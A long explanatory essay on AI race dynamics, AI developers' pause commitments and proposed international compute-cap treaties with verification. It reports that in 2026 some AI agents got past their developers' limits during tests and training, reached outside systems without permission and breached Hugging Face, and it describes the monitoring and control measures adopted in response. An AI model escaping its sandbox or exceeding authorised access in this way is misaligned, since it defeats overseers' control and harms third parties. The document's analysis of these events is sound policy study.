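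One difficulty is what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A promise is believable if breaking it would do the promiser more harm than good, but a large advantage in AI could change both the harm and the benefit. Losing $1 trillion in trade might deter a state from breaking its word today, but the same loss might seem trivial if AI later made its economy ten times larger and let it defeat its rivals without a fight.

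The type-shift problem is that the state's intentions can change. Its present leaders may be sincere, but an election could replace them, or power could change what they want. A rival that completely trusts today's government may still fear the one that will hold the advantage in five years.

States often try to make their promises believable through costly signals, actions whose downsides would be too great for a state that did not mean what it said. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

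| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | A dominant state may not need a good reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay it too |
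| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the money if it keeps its promise | Leaving assets with a third party | The assets may be worth less than victory |

The examples of troops and bases come from crises in which a state wants to show that it will fight. Such signals work badly when a state wants to show that it won't fight. An aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked early, because it hopes to dominate everyone later. It will accept any fixed loss that a peaceful state would accept, so its rivals learn nothing from the signal. A deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks its word is more promising, but it would have to be enormous.

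Real rivals will be less certain than this, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against that government. The overall threat is 10 percent. If imperfect signals lowered the last probability to 20 percent, the threat would fall to 4 percent, which might be enough to prevent a war. The promise may also need to hold only until the rival catches up.

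### The case against racing

In October 2026, Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States should avoid provoking a race with China. One risk is that the United States would lose, since at most one side can win a race to superintelligence and nothing ensures that the winner would be American.

A race could also lead to war. It would encourage both countries to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and leave them less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack before it was too late, and tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could trigger such an attack. Rendall and his co-authors also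 see reasons to doubt that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless.

The risk they consider new is that both countries lose control of AI. A race would leave less time to solve alignment, take money and people away from safety research, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research. The winning country might then be unable to control what it had built.

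They also dispute the belief that a race between the two states has already begun. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and much of the claim that it is trying comes from American companies and officials. The United States has also loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two were racing.

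This evidence is suggestive but limited. A government racing in secret would try to look much the same from outside, and the chip sales show more about Washington's intentions than Beijing's. Chinese companies might also race each other without being told to. Still, for part of their argument, Rendall and colleagues need only the modest claim that American talk of a race could persuade an undecided China to join one.

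### The case for staying ahead

The opposing view is that the most cautious developer or state should stay in front, because if it stopped, it would leave the decision to somebody less careful. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely to gain a healthy lead. It could then use part of that lead to work on alignment at the critical moment, and afterwards use its strong position to set up international safety rules.

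The race models partly support him. When capabilities are public, the leader in the 2013 model chooses a safety level of ∆/*e*. If *e* is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, while one with a lead of 1 chooses complete safety. But a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. A developer with the median lead on Epoch AI's index could do about seven weeks of extra safety work before a rival caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that being slightly ahead of a bitter rival can be more dangerous than being level with it.

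Whether racing lowers the overall risk of disaster depends on how much caution a developer gives up to stay ahead. Suppose a cautious developer's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, a reckless rival's has a 40 percent chance, and each developer is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 25 percent. If the cautious developer speeds up, it might win 80 percent of the time, but its own risk might rise to 20 percent and its rival's to 50 percent. The overall risk would then be 26 percent, slightly worse than before. If its own risk rose to only 15 percent, the overall risk would fall to 22 percent.

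Developers cannot measure these numbers well, and each is likely to think of itself as the cautious one, so if they all accept Aschenbrenner's argument, they all speed up. Competition may also make the cautious side less cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that greatly fears a disaster chooses less safety when its rival is less fearful than when its rival is equally fearful.

Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China waits while the United States becomes dominant, and then either accepts American rules or is defeated with acceptable losses. The plan also requires an American government that cares about alignment, and they think the Trump administration has shown little sign of caring. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become dictator of the United States. These objections are strong against a plan to dominate other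 states, but weaker against a company that only stays close enough to the frontier to study the most capable models, since this does not threaten anyone's survival.

Neither side's argument settles what a cautious state should do if a rival really is racing. A state that slowed down would lose influence without removing the danger. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could still do safety research and give the results away, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research would help more with a careless rival than with one that refused to spend any time on safety, and some discoveries might make AI more capable as well as safer.

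### When restraint is rational

Restraint makes most sense when there are few rivals and losing the race would be much less bad than a disaster. In the 2013 model, if nobody knows anyone's capability, every team chooses full safety when enmity, *e*, is at most µ/*n*. If µ is 1.5, that limit is 0.75 for two teams but only 0.3 for five. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" corresponds to an enmity above 1, and people who feel that way about a rival have little reason to hold back. A company that would only lose some sales to a competitor should feel much less enmity.

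Rivals also need to see what each other is doing. Suppose a company gains 1 unit of profit a month by secretly breaking an understanding to go slowly. Once its rival notices, both race for two years, and each loses 0.25 units a month compared with going slowly. The race costs the company 6 units, so cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than six months. If rivals inspected each other closely enough to catch cheating sooner, even a selfish company would keep its word.

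A disaster that ended the company would make cheating even less attractive, but only if the company believed its own speed added to the danger. If it thought a reckless rival would soon cause the disaster anyway, it might see little point in waiting. One developer outside the understanding can therefore weaken the restraint of all those inside it. Companies at the frontier today can also build and use new models long before their rivals see them.

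## What happened when AI developers tried to hold back?

Race models suggest that a developer will struggle to keep a promise to hold back when its rivals are close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened such promises as competition has grown. But in 2026, both companies also stopped valuable work, sometimes for weeks, when they found specific dangers in their own systems.

### Promises made in advance

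In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

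A promise like this could do some good. In the 2013 race model, if µ is 1.5, *e* is 0.5 and nobody knows anyone's capability, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 40 to 25 percent. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to qualify, so it could keep competing because it expected to finish first or considered the leading project unsafe.

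In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause as one of the ways it had tied its incentives to a good outcome. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not repeat it when he restated the company's principles in April 2026. In *Our principles*, he instead expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

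In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. This goes a little too far, because the new principles do not withdraw the Charter's clause about stepping aside, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But the newer commitment is weaker, because it includes no condition that would oblige OpenAI to stop competing.

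OpenAI had already made another of its promises depend on what rivals did. It uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

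Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism, but there is a reasonable argument for it. If people can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI may protect nobody by refusing the same help, and may lose customers to the less careful company. The requirement to stay more protective would also stop two companies with the same rule from repeatedly undercutting each other. It would not stop a third company without the rule from leading both to lower their safeguards almost to its own level. Each small adjustment might pass the test of not meaningfully increasing overall risk, even if many together would fail it.

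Anthropic changed a more basic promise, its commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor and Transformer both reported the change that month, Transformer under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*. The top model on Epoch AI's index has typically kept its place for about seven weeks, so Anthropic could lack a significant lead most of the time.

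In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* repeats its author's judgment at the time that this was "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. Developers might all keep such a promise if they could monitor each other, but it gives no protection while any of them refuses.

Competition is the clearest explanation for two of these changes, because OpenAI's 2025 provision and Anthropic's 2026 policy both make restraint depend explicitly on rivals. It is a less certain explanation for the missing Charter clause, because OpenAI may have decided that a promise written for a small research organisation no longer suited one of the largest companies in the field.

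### What the companies stopped in 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 came after AI agents got past their developers' limits during tests or training and reached outside computers without permission. The table lists the main cases in which OpenAI or Anthropic held something back.

| Company | What it held back | Main reason | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | The model's skill at hacking | February to June |
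| OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | The incidents, and Astra's skill at hacking | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of training | Similar incidents of its own | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An incident during training | 11 days |
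| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | Higher standards for security and alignment | At least six weeks |

OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and gave the restart date of its largest run in *Path to Astra*. The figure of 11 days comes from *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of a safety post that OpenAI published in November. Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later confirmed that the company had held the model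 back.

Almost all of this evidence therefore comes from the companies themselves. Some of it is more believable because it embarrassed them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

Most of the pauses were short even by industry standards. Eleven days is less than a quarter of the median lead on Epoch AI's index, and two weeks is less than a third. Mythos is the main exception. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that holding it back had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

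The new safeguards may slow OpenAI down more than the pauses did. Closer monitoring, now mandatory for its most capable training runs, adds about 20 percent to the computing power a run needs. On the same computers, a ten-week run would take 12 weeks, so monitoring would delay every run of that length by as much as the August pause did. OpenAI has also cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which it expects to delay releases.

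These measures apply to work inside the company, whereas many earlier promises were about releasing models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that developing and testing models internally gets riskier as the models become more capable.

After OpenAI disclosed the most serious incident, a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, and it suspended some of its work. No rival came closer to matching a pause, but Anthropic was responding to its own incidents. The two companies did not stop together in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to halt its most capable models. OpenAI later said that this halt had a "real competitive cost" and that the company was making major safety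 decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The companies may have been willing to stop in these cases because the danger had begun to affect them directly. A developer whose agents break into another company's computers may face lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so even a selfish one has reason to find out what went wrong. By contrast, a written promise to pause in some future situation commits a developer to accepting a loss over a danger nobody has yet seen.

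Developers may be more likely to stop for dangers that give a warning. The incidents of 2026 did limited damage, and people could still shut the agents down. A system that people could not restrain might give no such warning, or none that was clear until it was too late to stop it. The pauses are therefore good evidence that competition does not always prevent restraint, but much weaker evidence that a developer would hold back in time to prevent a permanent loss of control.

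Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also had a limited effect. OpenAI kept that model from the public but released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after news of the shelving broke. This may be exactly how a safety process should work, if OpenAI fixed the fault before going on. But it delayed the next change of leader by only weeks and didn't limit how capable the later model could be.

### Calls to slow down together

A developer that fears falling behind might still agree to slow down if its rivals did so at the same time. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for a slower pace. In September, Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

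Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he argued, models could teach researchers a great deal about alignment, and AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

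He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination in the second step raised legal difficulties and would need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and an agreement to delay better models could look much like one.

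Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and supported independent evaluation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was more doubtful. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model. His example supports the view that a company can respond to a danger without a general agreement, but such a response doesn't help if the danger comes from a company that sees no reason to delay.

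President Trump refused to slow AI at all. On 29 September, he vowed never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported. That same day, however, he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. His refusal mattered because Amodei's second step depended on the government's help.

The first step, letting in embedded evaluators, made the most progress. Anthropic began working with them, and in November OpenAI did the same with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Amodei has long argued for what he calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. OpenAI's decision fits this theory well. But this was also the easiest step for a competitor to copy, because it does not require a company to slow down.

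Even this promise may have narrowed in practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies for admitting evaluators but says that neither gives them all the access an employee would have. He says this is partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators cannot confirm that a company has paused a project they cannot see.

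### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November, Amodei announced something closer to an actual slowdown. Anthropic had decided it needed better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, so it postponed the first and longest stage of that training by at least six weeks, from November to January. As quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

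Tech Trenches is unimpressed because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and the company alone decides when it is ready to begin. In October, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month and presented it as a business risk. It kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's announcement, though index funds were also due to buy them that day.

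The strongest of these points are that outsiders cannot check the dates and that Anthropic's motives were mixed. Anthropic told investors that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft, which a company would want to do even if it cared only about profit. But that disclosure also makes the delay more believable, as Tech Trenches itself accepts, because a company takes a legal risk if it makes false statements to investors. The November releases are weak evidence of how much the delay set Anthropic back, since a delay at the start of training affects models that would have come out months later.

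The delay is also much shorter than the time Amodei had asked for. A company would need about nine such delays to gain one extra year, and about 17 to gain two. He believes that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if Chinese developers kept their pace, four to nine delays would erase that lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

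Anthropic adopted another limit, on using AI systems to build their successors. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research that would make later ones more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction under control. He wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Both the rule and the proposed law would exempt safety research.

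The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 12 weeks, and each one makes research 20 percent faster than the last. Waiting two weeks before using each model for capability research would set the company back only about three days per model. With a 90-day wait, the company would finish each new model before it could use the previous one for this research, so only older models could do capability research on the new one. The company would still have to decide how to classify research that made a model both safer and more capable.

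Anthropic regards these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He proposes a law that would let regulators block the training of a model if its capabilities passed a certain threshold without a matching improvement in safety, but he does not say where the thresholds should be.

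### A limit on how intelligent AI may become

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in one respect by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

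OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to decide where the thresholds lie. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*1, *p*2 and so on up to *pN*, its perplexity is

(*p*1 × *p*2 × … × *pN*)^(−1/*N*).

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

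Perplexity would give developers a common number to watch if they measured it on the same text in the same way. But with a limit based on perplexity alone, they could easily miss large gains in ability, because further training with rewards can make a model much better at long tasks, including hacking, without making it any better at predicting text. Altman describes the proposal as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

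A limit on capability would address supersession more directly than any of the pauses did, but only if every frontier developer kept to it. OpenAI similarly says that safety standards must be shared, or more cautious companies will be at a "competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

Both companies have also made broader promises about when they would stop altogether. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. Neither promise depends on what rivals do, which makes them stronger, as written, than the policies of 2025 and early 2026. But each company would decide for itself whether its condition for stopping had been met, and it would have a great deal to lose by stopping. Mowshowitz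 objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out in time if he were wrong.

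## Could an international agreement keep more intelligent systems from being built?

A company that limits its own models can't stop a rival from building a better one, but governments acting together could forbid everyone from building one. Such an agreement might hold back more intelligent systems for some years, but it would need the United States and China to lead it, inspectors who could find hidden computers, and limits that tightened as AI software improved. By December 2026, the two countries had agreed to do little more than talk and warn each other about serious incidents.

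### What the proposals forbid

The simplest proposal is a ban on superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. In September 2026, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for a ban in the British parliament, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. No government has enacted such a ban, and a national law would not stop developers in other countries.

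A ban also needs a definition that officials can apply before anyone builds the forbidden system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no regulator could safely test for. But an executive order of 29 September told US federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so official American usage of the term already includes ordinary chatbots.

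Treaty drafters have therefore looked for something they can measure in advance, usually computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wrote a much more detailed draft. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and hardware in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

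| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve it |
| Training a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Adding more than 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model | Forbidden |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |
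| Research on better general-purpose training methods or AI chips | Monitored or forbidden |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the maximum. People could still use existing models, and officials could make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council where each had a veto. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because members would not sell AI chips to outsiders.

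Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the alternative is worse, because whoever built an aligned superintelligence first could gain more power than any government has now. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away, the world would make these sacrifices for much less benefit.

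### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that deterrence could restrain states without a treaty. In their view, a state would act to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it. It could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, attack the data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

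The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious weakness. In nuclear deterrence, countries threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous system is finished, when the rival may appear to be training just another product. Since each new leading model is usually only slightly better than the last, governments have no clear signal for when to act. A government may therefore act too late because it waited for certainty, or start a war over a harmless model by acting early.

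Researchers also disagree about whether states would attack. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors, who expect preventive conflict, at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the other. They also cite Coates, who doubts that merely having powerful AI would give a country a decisive strategic advantage. If Coates is right and governments know it, they have less reason to risk a war.

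Iran's nuclear programme suggests that sabotage can delay a project without ending it. The cyberweapon Stuxnet, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. Fifteen years later, Israel and the United States still thought it necessary to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. An AI project might recover faster, because its staff can keep copies of a model's weights in many places, though they would still need computers to train the next model.

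Deterrence would also fail if two rivals advanced together and neither felt threatened enough to strike. The MIRI draft allows sabotage and military force only if sanctions and other pressure fail. A state that used force would have to explain which activities it was targeting and when it would stop. Shared rules about what counts as a violation might make the threat of force more believable and an accidental war less likely.

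### Checking declared computers

Verification under the MIRI draft would begin with counting chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than ideas. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, register it and place it in a declared facility. Officials could use sales records, electricity consumption and interviews with people who build data centres. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

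New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. The supply chain may not stay this narrow, since China is developing its own.

Inspectors would then monitor the declared data centres with cameras and seals and measure their electricity use, heat and network traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, already has more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals in place.

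Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were computing. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore let a company run its models but install slow cables that made large-scale training impractical. This restriction may become less reliable as developers do more of their training by having models attempt tasks, which involves running the models a lot.

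The operator could also declare every computation, so that inspectors can repeat a random sample and compare results. If the operator lies about 1 percent of the segments of the computation and inspectors repeat 300 of them, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one lie, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. Inspectors would need trusted hardware and a complete record of what each chip did, because otherwise the operator could leave the forbidden work out of the declaration.

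For permitted training above 10^22 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the code in writing and confirm that it used only methods on an approved list. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, its operator would have to switch them off.

Governments could already use cameras, seals, meters, sales records and human inspectors to check compliance. Reliable ways to check a computation without exposing military or commercial secrets are much less developed. Scher and colleagues describe research on AI verification as at an early stage, even though they draw on two longer studies from 2025, one by Baker and colleagues and one by Harack and colleagues.

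The draft also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025, it was not obvious that these models could do much to help create superintelligence. A year later, Claude was leading a substantial share of Anthropic's research, by the company's own estimate. An agreement signed now would require checking what models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones, which would be more intrusive and may be much harder.

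### Ruling out hidden ones

Inspectors can check a declared site by comparing what they find there with what the operator said. A secret project is harder to detect because it could be anywhere, and finding nothing at one site is little evidence about the next. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining a treaty that banned such weapons.

The difficulty depends on the size of the project. For each cluster, the table shows whether Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find it, and how long the cluster would need to perform 10^24 FLOP if its chips ran at half their maximum speed.

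| Size of cluster, in H100s | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Agencies could probably find it | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Close to the size at which searching may become quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 2 years |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which agencies might miss, could therefore exceed the main limit in under two weeks. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly eight times what DeepSeek-R1 needed. The result would not necessarily be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous. But that margin has to be large enough to cover whatever inspectors miss.

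A search can make a secret project unlikely without ruling it out. Suppose that the American government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has one, and that a search would find it 90 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 percent.

To bring it below 0.1 percent, the search would have to find such projects about 99.6 percent of the time. The Chinese government would have to make the same calculation about the United States.

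Using several independent methods to detect secret projects would help. If satellites, sales records and informants each missed 30 percent of them, only about 3 percent would escape all three. But a state that planned to cheat would try to evade all three at once, perhaps by putting a few trusted people and untraceable chips inside a military base. The draft therefore offers whistleblowers asylum and protects their families. Someone who feared superintelligence might well report a project that satellites could not detect.

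Countries could also request surprise inspections, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 a year in any one country. These inspections would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A refusal would alarm the other country without revealing what was inside the building, though that country would still have its own intelligence agencies.

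### What limits built into chips could add

If chips could report or restrict their own activity, inspectors would not need to watch them so closely. A chip might confirm its location, record what kind of work it did, or limit how fast it exchanged data with other chips. It might also need a temporary licence to run. If every licence lasted 90 days and the US and Chinese governments both had to approve it, a stolen chip would stop working within three months.

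Such locks would also make it harder to leave an agreement, since the other side could stop renewing the licences. The MIRI draft mentions this option, along with switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, but doesn't require either. A country might reasonably hesitate to let a rival disable the computers its hospitals and companies use, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could do enormous damage.

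In late 2025, chips' built-in limits were not ready for this use. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state, and they knew of no significant progress since. Less secure versions might take only months. Adding the limits to existing chips could take another one or two years, assuming officials already knew where the chips were. Built-in limits therefore make declared chips easier to control, but officials would still have to search for undeclared ones, including any from a secret factory.

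### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount they need falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years they need 1/*r*^*t* of the original amount. If *r* were 3, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Under an agreement that limited each model to 10^24 FLOP, developers could therefore keep building more capable models by using the full amount.

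Scher and colleagues take the figure of 3 from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, but it may be far too low. In December 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is how quickly developers reduce the computing needed to match an existing capability. It may be faster than progress at the frontier, but it is the relevant measure for a secret project trying to copy a known model.

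The table compares several rates. The third column shows how long 16 H100s would need, after five years, to match a model that originally took 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how soon that model's requirement would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level below which training needs no approval. The rate of 1.3 only illustrates what a successful ban on research might achieve.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Total fall over five years | Time needed on 16 H100s | Years until approval is unnecessary |
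|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.7 times | 6 months | 17.6 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 3 days | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 2 hours | 2.6 |
| 16 times | About 1 million times | 1 minute | 1.7 |

The fastest row is only a rough guide, since no trend like this can continue forever. Past progress also came from developers running large experiments, which the agreement would stop. But people learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests there is still a lot of room for improvement.

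A fixed limit on computing loses its value unless officials keep lowering it. If the limit on unmonitored hardware had to fall by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and would later have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

This is their main reason for restricting research. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few specialised chips that counting them would be useless.

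A research ban might be practical at first because few people do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in organisations doing similar work. The ban would work much better against open conferences and company laboratories than against a few people working on a laptop. It would be weaker still if existing AI systems could do the research for them. The ban could also slow alignment research that also makes AI more capable.

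The draft's voting rule could also weaken its limits over time. Its technical body can lower a limit for 30 days in an emergency, but the United States and China must both agree to keep the change. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but either country could relax a limit in practice by vetoing a reduction, because an unchanged limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve. A better rule would lower the limits automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop.

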